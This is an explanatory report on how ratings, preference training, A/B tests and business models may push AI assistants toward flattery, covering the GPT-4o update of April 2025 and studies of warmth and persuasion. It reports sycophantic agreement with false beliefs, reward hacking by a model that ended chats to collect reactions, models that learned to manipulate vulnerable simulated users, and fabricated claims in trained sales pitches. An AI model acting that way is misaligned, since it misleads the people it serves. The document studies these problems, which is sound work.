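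Researchers have had trouble predicting how different users will respond. Cheng and colleagues found that no trait they tested, including age, gender, personality and experience with AI, significantly changed how much flattery increased trust or the wish to return. Reactions to companion-like behaviour seem to vary more. In *CompanionSim* (2026), women rated chatbots that behaved like companions as less likeable and less trustworthy, while men and younger participants showed no significant reaction. Claims by the chatbot about its relationship with the user lowered ratings most consistently, but reminders that it was an AI also made it less likeable.

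Research on earlier chatbots was just as mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more even though its advice was worse. Most of the experiments described here used British or American participants, and tastes may differ elsewhere. In posts about GPT-4o's removal, for example, attachment was far more common in Japanese than in English.

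If the best level of flattery varies from person to person, the average of users' preferred levels can mislead a company. Suppose half of users are happiest at 40 on the invented scale and half at 90. A single assistant set at 65 would suit neither group very well. A company that adjusted the level for each user could please both, but the half who like 90 would get more flattery than they would from any single product.

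### Who stays?

None of these experiments measured whether people kept using a product because of its manner. The closest evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, in which 84.3% of people with a chatbot completed every session. The rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers paid participants and gave them a $10 bonus for finishing, an incentive that ordinary users don't have.

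A proper test would randomly assign new users to assistants that differed in warmth and agreement, then count how many were still using them six months later. It would have to be large. If 80% of subscribers normally stay for six months and flattery raises this to 81%, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kirk and colleagues had 3,534 people in their two trials combined.

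Only the companies can easily run such a trial. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, so two groups of that size would include fewer than one in ten thousand of them. OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which random groups of users receive different versions, before its flattering update of April 2025. A trial of only a few weeks would largely measure the early appeal of friendliness, which had mostly faded by the end of Kirk's month-long study. It would also be too short to capture cases such as a start-up founder who feels encouraged at first but discovers six months later that the plan was never any good.

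## How does user approval get trained into a model?

A company can already tell what its users like from their ratings, emoji reactions and daily usage figures. It can use this data to train a model, or to decide which of several finished versions to release.

### From ratings to rewards

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether his short story is ready to send to a magazine. The model writes two replies, one calling the story wonderful and the other pointing out that the ending doesn't work. A rater reads both and picks one. From many choices like this, the company trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. It usually does so by giving each reply a score r, such that the chance of a rater choosing reply A over reply B is

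1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If people choose the flattering reply 62% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. That number depends only on how often people chose the reply, so it doesn't distinguish people who may have liked the praise from those who may have thought the story really was wonderful.

In the next step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Pushed too far, this can produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty, β, for drifting from the starting model. The ideal result of this preference training is

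new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger change. Suppose the starting model flattered people like this man 20% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4. At β = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.49/0.5) ≈ 2.66, which gives 2.66 to 4, so the model now flatters them about 40% of the time.

| Penalty for drifting (β) | Flattering replies after training |
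|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 64% |

Under the formula, the model flatters nearly every time as β approaches zero, even though raters chose the flattering reply over the frank one only 62% of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore lead the model to flatter even the people who prefer frank replies.

Training can also reduce flattery. If people chose the flattering reply only 45% of the time, training at β = 0.25 would cut it from 20% to 10%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Preference training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often exactly when, among the replies it would already give, agreement correlates positively with the exponentially weighted reward. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. A model that started at 1% would reach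 only 7% at β = 0.25.

Training can reduce flattery even when flattery wins most comparisons. For example, a flattering reply might beat each of nine mediocre corrections 60% of the time but lose to a tenth, excellent one 99% of the time. It would win 54% of comparisons overall, but its reward would be slightly below the corrections' average, because its large deficit against the excellent correction outweighs its small leads over the other nine. If the starting model is equally likely to give each correction, training will then reduce flattery. A company that teaches its model to correct people well may therefore have less trouble with flattery.

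Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with users. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Much of the damage from preference training may therefore be concentrated in the minority of questions where reward models favour agreement.

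The same paper derives a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the short-story example, a penalty of 0.49 would hold flattery at 20%. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction depends on reliably detecting unwarranted agreement, which is much harder for a short story than for a trivia question.

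### Ratings from the users themselves

Companies often pay trained annotators to rate replies by written guidelines. Ratings from users are cheaper and more plentiful, but users are judging replies to their own questions and may have a personal stake that paid annotators lack, as when they ask for feedback on a short story they wrote. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using ratings from users makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that agrees with it.

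In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta researchers tested training Meta AI on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can leave on its messages. Users leave them on only about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. New users whose share of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the reactions and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then gave random groups of users different versions of the assistant.

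| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model's tone became bubblier, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. These goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

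A company trying to prolong conversations would not want this, so training for approval and training for engagement can produce different behavior. The trial did not measure sycophancy, but Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, which suggests it would do little to discourage pleasant falsehoods.

### Choosing which version to release

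Even if a company never trains on user approval, that approval can shape the assistant when the company chooses between versions. Developers make several versions, run an A/B test and release the one that people return to most. If the more flattering versions tend to retain users better, the assistant will become more flattering over successive releases.

Suppose a company makes five candidates for each release. They differ in how often they flatter, purely by accident, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The correlation between flattery and measured retention is a modest 0.3. If the scores follow bell curves, the best of five is typically 1.16 standard deviations above average on retention, so choosing it raises flattery by an average of

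0.3 × 1.16 × 4 ≈ 1.4 points.

After five such releases, each starting from the last winner, the model's rate of flattery rises from 20% to 27%. Nobody at the company has trained for flattery, and they won't notice the increase unless they measure it. If existing models already flatter more than users like, the correlation could be negative, and the same process would make the assistant more frank.

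Makers of companion-style products have openly selected for engagement. Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, built a reward model from users' behaviour and used it to reject low-scoring replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The underlying model was far weaker than today's, so part of the gain may have come from filtering out nonsense.

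Meta has done the same on a larger scale with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, while another model predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes. Meta tested each new version on users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged. The eighth was over-optimized for the reward model. On samples of user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but users engaged 2.9% less. Meta's list of the main traits it monitored includes preachiness, needless refusals and emoji, but not flattery.

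A company can select for retention and still limit flattery if it checks for flattery first. Slingshot AI does this with Ash, a mental health chatbot, according to *SAGE* (2026). It tests up to three new sets of written instructions at a time and excludes any that make the chatbot less safe or more sycophantic. Of the rest, it favours the one that brings the most users back the next day. Slingshot would rather measure whether people's depression improves, but surveys are burdensome and many people drop out, while the system logs return visits automatically. A check like this would prevent the rise from 20% to 27% in the example above if it caught the kinds of flattery that users reward.

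### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o incorporated user approval at both stages. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, explains the company's part. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds accounts from current and former employees.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

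Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told the Times. The rate of return had become an important measure at OpenAI by then, although tracking usage at all had been controversial inside the company in early 2023.

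HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". The team said HH felt off. According to the Times, it was too prone to keeping conversations going and validating users in over-the-top language, and the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers found the behaviour slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

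OpenAI chose the figures over its testers' impressions. It began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

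The most vocal users hated the version that had won the A/B test, perhaps partly because people in the test were mostly reacting to replies about their own lives, while the critics were sharing replies for strangers to judge. Praise for a soggy cereal café may please the person planning to open one, but it sounds absurd to everyone else. The test also involved a small number of people for a limited time, and some of them might have tired of the praise later. But people who complain online aren't a random sample, so the backlash doesn't prove that the test was wrong about the average user.

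The episode is the best evidence that the process in step 5 of the argument can happen at a major company. The company used user approval in training, the resulting model did well on a test that rewarded daily use, and the company overruled the people who noticed the problem. The episode is weaker evidence that competition was responsible, since a monopolist with the same feedback buttons and tests could have made the same mistake. The quick reversal also shows that bad publicity can outweigh good usage figures.

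That reversal was only partial. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that Altman also considered too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Because each version combines a manner with a set of abilities, a company may keep unwanted flattery to avoid losing the abilities.

Good averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An A/B test that reports one average for all users could easily miss this, and so could a tester who isn't vulnerable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people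 having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases don't establish that OpenAI's models had learned to target particular users.

### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it deceptive. The researchers had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second method, shown in the table, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

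Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
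| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Some of the fabrications were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't specify the material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. Training also increased the share of campaign statements that were populist, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen.

The paper's best-known figures sound more dramatic. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons, and the 14% is the rise from 2.3% to 2.6%. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, in the last row of the table, is large, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check.

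Deception and success did not always rise together. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by more than half while its win rate hardly changed. Some of the fabrication may have come from fine-tuning a small model rather than from competition. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two causes.

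The simulated audiences are a further limitation. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age and income, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama. The trained version won 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This confirms that the pitches were more persuasive, but those people never received the products, so they could not discover false claims, such as that a watch case was silicone.

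Someone who uses an assistant every day has more chances to notice a falsehood than someone who reads a single advertisement, so the experiment better represents a company seeking new users than one trying to keep existing users. It still shows that a model can become less honest when its developers reward only success with an audience.

### Does training for warmth reduce accuracy?

Training an assistant to be kind can make it flatter users even if the company ignores their ratings, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbots' replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions about general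 knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The size of the increase depended on what the user said.

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by the warm model |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
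| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |

In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model gently corrected them, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. People who are sad may be the most likely to want a warm assistant, but in this experiment warmth reduced accuracy most for them.

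Ibrahim and colleagues tested why the warm models made more errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, apart from the smallest Llama, so they had not simply become less capable. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The most important check was training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

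Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, which responds to a 2025 preprint of the study. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. If warmth were the cause, training on the original replies should have done little harm. The table shows the change in accuracy on two of the tests that both papers used.

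| Model | Misconceptions: original replies | Misconceptions: warm replies | General knowledge: original replies | General knowledge: warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −9 points | −9 points | −2 points | −6 points |
| Qwen | −9 points | −6 points | −5 points | −9 points |
| DeepSeek | −3 points | −2 points | −14 points | −5 points |

On average, training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from training on casual conversations that look nothing like the test questions.

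The cold models in the earlier study are hard to reconcile with this, since they were trained on the same conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. Model size may explain part of the difference, because the cold-style check used larger models, and small ones seem to lose abilities more easily during any further training. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations. For now, the evidence that warmth itself reduces accuracy is stronger for larger models, which are closer to the ones people use.

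### Keeping the warmth

According to both papers, developers can do better than using the same warmth for every task. Shi and colleagues built a training set of 4,803 examples in which the tone depended on the task. Replies were direct for maths and logic, professional for medicine, firm when a user pressed for agreement, and warm only for emotional support. The researchers compared this set with uniformly warm replies to the same prompts.

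Because the examples resembled the tests, both versions largely kept their accuracy on general knowledge and common misconceptions. They differed more on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Although defenders of warmth ran the experiment, uniform warmth lowered honesty scores for all three models, with Llama's dropping from 50% to 27%. Varying the tone lowered Llama's score only to 42% and raised Qwen's from 31% to 51%.

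Models that varied their tone also usually scored lower on empathy than the uniformly warm models, and they remained sycophantic. On a test that forced models to either agree or disagree with a user, varying the tone reduced Llama's rate of sycophantic answers only from about 96% to 90%. A firm tone in the right places evidently isn't enough, and developers probably have to reward justified disagreement directly.

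To do that, they need a test that can tell kindness from flattery. *FIGS* (2026) uses pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair reaches the conclusion the facts support, and the other just endorses the user's view. Only the second should count as sycophantic. An older scoring tool, ELEPHANT, wrongly flags some warm replies of the first kind as sycophantic. One of these sympathised with a recruiter but said that calling a candidate a "shoo-in" without a written offer had done real harm, and that the recruiter should own up to the mistake. A company that used such a score to block releases would be pushed towards a colder assistant, and could lose users who want both sympathy and the truth.

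## Does the way an assistant earns money change the pressure?

How much a company loses when a user leaves depends on whether and how that user paid. A free user may have been costing the company money, while a subscriber brought in $20 a month whether she wrote every hour or once every two weeks. Assistants also earn money from advertisers, from developers who pay by the token, and from contracts with businesses.

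### What one more message is worth

A social media company nearly always makes money from an extra minute of use, because users write the posts for free, showing one more post costs almost nothing, and each post makes room for another ad. An AI assistant has to compute each new reply, so extra use adds to the company's costs.

Suppose a model reads 2,000 tokens, mostly earlier conversation, to answer a message, and writes 400 tokens, or about 300 words. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Anthropic's September 2026 developer prices as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for Claude Fable 5.1, and $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5. At those prices, the message costs 4 cents on Fable and 0.8 cents on Sonnet. Anthropic's own cost is presumably lower, since the price also has to cover research and salaries. The table assumes it is half the price.

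It also uses an advertising price from ChatGPT. According to an unofficial guide, *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, advertisers paid about $60 per thousand views at launch, and the price then fell towards $25, or 2.5 cents a view.

| Who sends one more message | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user who sees no ad (cheaper model) | 0 | 0.4¢ | −0.4¢ |
| Free user who sees one ad (cheaper model) | 2.5¢ | 0.4¢ | +2.1¢ |
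| Subscriber on a flat plan (stronger model) | 0 | 2¢ | −2¢ |
| Developer paying by the token (stronger model) | 4¢ | 2¢ | +2¢ |

Claude Pro costs $20 a month and Claude Max $100 to $200, according to inter.capital, an investment site. If each message costs the company 2 cents, a Pro subscriber who sends ten messages a day costs it $6 a month. One who sends 50 a day costs it $30, so it loses $10 a month on that subscriber. The company can limit the subscriber's use or sell them the more expensive plan, and either makes the flat fee more like paying by use.

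Most users cost far less than that to serve. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI's computing cost an estimated $9 billion or more in 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. That comes to roughly $11 per user for the year, even counting the computing for training and business products.

The cost of computing discourages companies from prolonging conversations, but this effect is weakening. At the slower of the rates that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the cost of a given level of capability falls fivefold each year, so a 2-cent reply would cost 0.08 cents in two years. The $20 subscriber could then send more than 800 messages a day before the company lost money on her. Companies have kept moving subscribers to newer and more expensive models, which pushes the cost back up, but someone who wants companionship may not need the newest model.

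### Why a flat fee still rewards attachment

With a flat subscription, the company earns money from renewals rather than minutes of use. Suppose 5% of subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 20 months. If she sends ten messages a day, she brings in $14 a month after computing costs, or $280 in total. If a warmer manner cut cancellations to 4%, she would stay for 25 months and bring in $350. The company would earn more unless the warmth also led her to send at least 47% more messages.

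The most profitable subscriber is someone who would hate to lose the assistant but doesn't use it much. Such people are probably rare, because those who seldom open an app tend to notice the charge and cancel. A company may therefore treat daily use as an early sign that someone will renew, and end up pursuing engagement even though each extra message costs it money.

Most users also don't pay a flat fee. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts the number of Plus and Pro subscribers at 35 million, about 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. The rest brought in no subscription revenue, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to sell advertising.

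### Selling attention to advertisers

In 2003 the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole published a theory of two-sided markets, in which a platform such as a newspaper or credit card serves two groups and each group's demand depends on the other's. The platform has to decide both how much to charge in total and how to split the charges between the groups. It will often charge very little to the group that is hard to attract and recover the money from the group that wants to reach them. With an ad-supported assistant, advertisers pay for users' attention.

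The earlier line of brisk and chatty assistants shows what this does to competition. There, the price was c + t, the cost of serving a user plus the amount by which users mind a poor match. If advertisers pay a dollars for access to each user, serving her costs only c − a, and the price falls to

p = c + t − a.

For a casual user, let c and t each be $1 a month and a be $3. The formula gives a price of −$1, so the assistant is free and companies use the remaining dollar to compete through higher message limits, a better model or a more ingratiating manner.

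OpenAI is far from that point. Its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than $1 per user per year, while computing costs averaged about $11 per user in 2025.

OpenAI had to attract users before it could sell advertisers access to them. In December 2025, Altman postponed work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT's personalisation, speed and reliability. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* links the decision to Google, whose Gemini had grown from 450 million to 650 million monthly users between July and October. This supports step 2 of the argument, since OpenAI responded to a strong rival partly by making its product more personal. However, it was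 also preparing a more capable model.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with logged-in American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a sponsored box below the answer, with ads chosen to match the conversation, past chats and the user's response to earlier ads. Free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

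OpenAI's ad business passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks (Reuters, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, 2026). By October it covered 89 countries (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026) and had 100,000 advertisers (Forlini, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, 2026). Even so, OpenAI's advertising target for 2026 is $2.5 billion (SentiSense, *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads reach a $1 billion run rate*), and an Enders analyst told The Media Leader that the company seemed certain to miss it by a wide margin.

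The newest format appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads*, found it in use on 10 November.

Before the launch, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It also ruled out showing ads to users it believed were under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics.

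OpenAI chooses ads with a system separate from the one that writes ChatGPT's answers. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets the conversation and picks candidate ads, and an auction helps decide which one appears. If the ad system fails, the answer still arrives on time. Keeping the two systems separate is a sensible safeguard against a hotel chain paying to be included in a travel recommendation.

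Keeping ads from influencing replies does not stop advertising revenue from influencing which version of the model OpenAI releases. If one candidate brings people back more often, it creates more chances to show ads. The promise about time spent does not rule this out either, because a person can come back every day for two minutes. OpenAI's flattering candidate of April 2025 did well on daily return before ChatGPT had any ads.

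The way advertisers pay gives AI companies less reason to encourage long conversations, because in most campaigns advertisers now pay for a click or an outcome such as a sale. OpenAI's recommended bid at launch was $3 to $5 a click, equal to the price of 120 to 200 views at the later rate. Five minutes spent choosing a mattress could therefore earn OpenAI several dollars, while an hour of talk about a divorce uses computing power and, under the company's own rules, should show few ads or none.

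But the woman going through the divorce may need a mattress next month, and if she confides in ChatGPT, she will probably ask it which one to buy. If she allows it, OpenAI can also use what ChatGPT remembers about her to choose the ad. Advertising therefore makes attachment and memory indirectly valuable, especially when people confide in and shop with the same assistant. Meta went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads people see on its other services.

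OpenAI could also raise its revenue without changing the assistant, by showing more ads in existing conversations, which is simpler than lengthening them. In March, about 85% of American users on the two cheaper plans were eligible for ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on any given day, according to The Keyword. OpenAI may be tempted to lengthen conversations later, if it runs out of room for more ads and revenue is still below target.

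### Anthropic's refusal

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic says that Claude will remain free of ads. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. Any assistant could consider causes such as stress, habits or bedroom conditions, but one with advertisers also has to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads shown separately from the answers give a company a reason to increase how long people use the assistant and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on them.

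OpenAI's first nine months of advertising only partly fit that last prediction. The ads have spread to more countries and a new format, and OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. But it still says it keeps ads separate from answers and out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Refusing to run ads costs Anthropic very little. Emarketer forecasts that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. If that ratio held worldwide and Anthropic earned as much per user from ads as OpenAI does, ads would bring in about $150 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, ads would add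 about 0.2% to Anthropic's annual revenue.

The promise is also good marketing. PPC Land reports that Anthropic spent millions on a Super Bowl campaign attacking ads in ChatGPT. This doesn't make its argument about incentives wrong, but Anthropic has so little to gain from ads that it has not had to choose between the principle and the money. It has also left room to change the policy, saying that it will explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit it.

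### Customers who pay by the token or by contract

A company that sells tokens earns more when its model does more, so it is tempted to sell unnecessary work. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones. If the price per token stays the same, the same text costs about 30% more.

But a customer who pays by the token can see what flattery costs. A sentence or two of praise takes about 50 tokens, or a quarter of a cent at Fable 5.1's price. If every reply included that much praise, a business sending a million replies a day would pay $2,500 a day for it, and could remove most of it with one line of instructions. Developers also switch models when prices change. Forlini cites a report that software engineers were turning to OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts.

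Under a business contract, the person who chooses the assistant is often not the person who talks to it. A bank's technology chief wants few errors, good security and a predictable cost. An employee may love the assistant's praise for his memos, but he doesn't decide whether to renew the contract. Anthropic has more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026). Sacra reports that its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Buyers of that size have the money to test a model for sycophancy before they buy it.

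The employee still has some influence, because the bank will buy fewer licences next year if staff ignore an assistant they find cold. The buyer's interests can also differ from the user's, as when a shop wants its customer-service assistant to be charming enough to talk people out of a refund. Some of the businesses buying tokens make companion apps, and their incentives depend on how they charge their own customers.

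### Companion apps

A companion app has little to sell except the relationship. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports that Replika and Kindroid charge for better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content, while Character.AI charges for memory, faster replies, newer models and the removal of ads. The paper argues that these companies are really selling continuity, so that users end up paying for their own reliance on the companion. General assistants charge for some of the same features. ChatGPT Go offers more memory and messages than the free plan, but no sexual content, since OpenAI shelved its planned "adult mode".

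Computing costs restrain these apps less, because a convincing character doesn't need a leading model. Suppose a small model costs 0.05 cents a message. A user who sends 200 messages a day would then cost the company $3 a month, which leaves a profit even on an unlimited $10 plan. Where an app does limit free messages, an argument with a character can lead a user to subscribe, as with the woman who had to pay to finish an argument with her AI boyfriend.

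Users who recognise the harm and are unhappy about it don't necessarily take their money elsewhere, so a company can keep its revenue. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Many saw risks such as dependency and blamed the design of the product, but they managed those risks themselves and kept using the products. The study was open only to people with repeated or sustained use, so it can't show how many others had left.

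Companion app companies depend on their users' attachment, which tempts them to pressure users but should also make them more careful about sudden changes. Eom and colleagues point out that such a company damages its main product when it changes a character, whereas a company like OpenAI may retire a model for reasons unrelated to the people attached to it.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic get their money

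OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, more than half of it from business customers, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). Consumers and advertisers therefore brought in less than $5 billion. At the rate reported in August, advertising came to about $250 million a quarter, or 2.5% of total revenue. For now, a user who is fond of the assistant is commercially valuable to OpenAI mostly because of her subscription.

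According to MediaPost, businesses provide more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company should have a weaker incentive to pursue engagement. That incentive still isn't negligible. If the rest came from consumers, they could have paid Anthropic as much as $3.4 billion in the third quarter, not so far below OpenAI's figure despite Anthropic's much smaller audience. But many of those subscribers probably pay for help with programming, where reliability matters more than charm.

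The two companies' shares are not strictly comparable. When a customer buys a model through a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own cut of about 20%, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's business share would be higher.

Revenue shares are also a poor guide to who shapes the product from day to day. A model trained for banks and programmers may keep the same manner when consumers use it, so they would also get the reliability that businesses prefer. But a company can just as easily tune a separate version for its consumer app, using feedback from the people who chat with it.

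Google and Meta are harder to judge by this measure because they earn most of their money from advertising on other products. Either can run an assistant at a loss for years if it keeps people searching or scrolling, so the cost of long conversations restrains them less than it restrains a company whose assistant has to cover its own costs.

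## What have the companies done?

No major company appears to have published a long trial of how warmth and flattery affect retention, so the next best evidence is what the companies released, changed and abandoned in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI came close to testing step 5 of the argument in the second half of 2025, when it faced heavy competition and made its assistant less flattering.

### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

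In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It validated users less than GPT-4o had and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The flattering April update had embarrassed OpenAI, and the company's own research gave it another reason for caution. With a team at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

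Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. But many users found it cold. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers, and on 15 August it made GPT-5 warmer, saying its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

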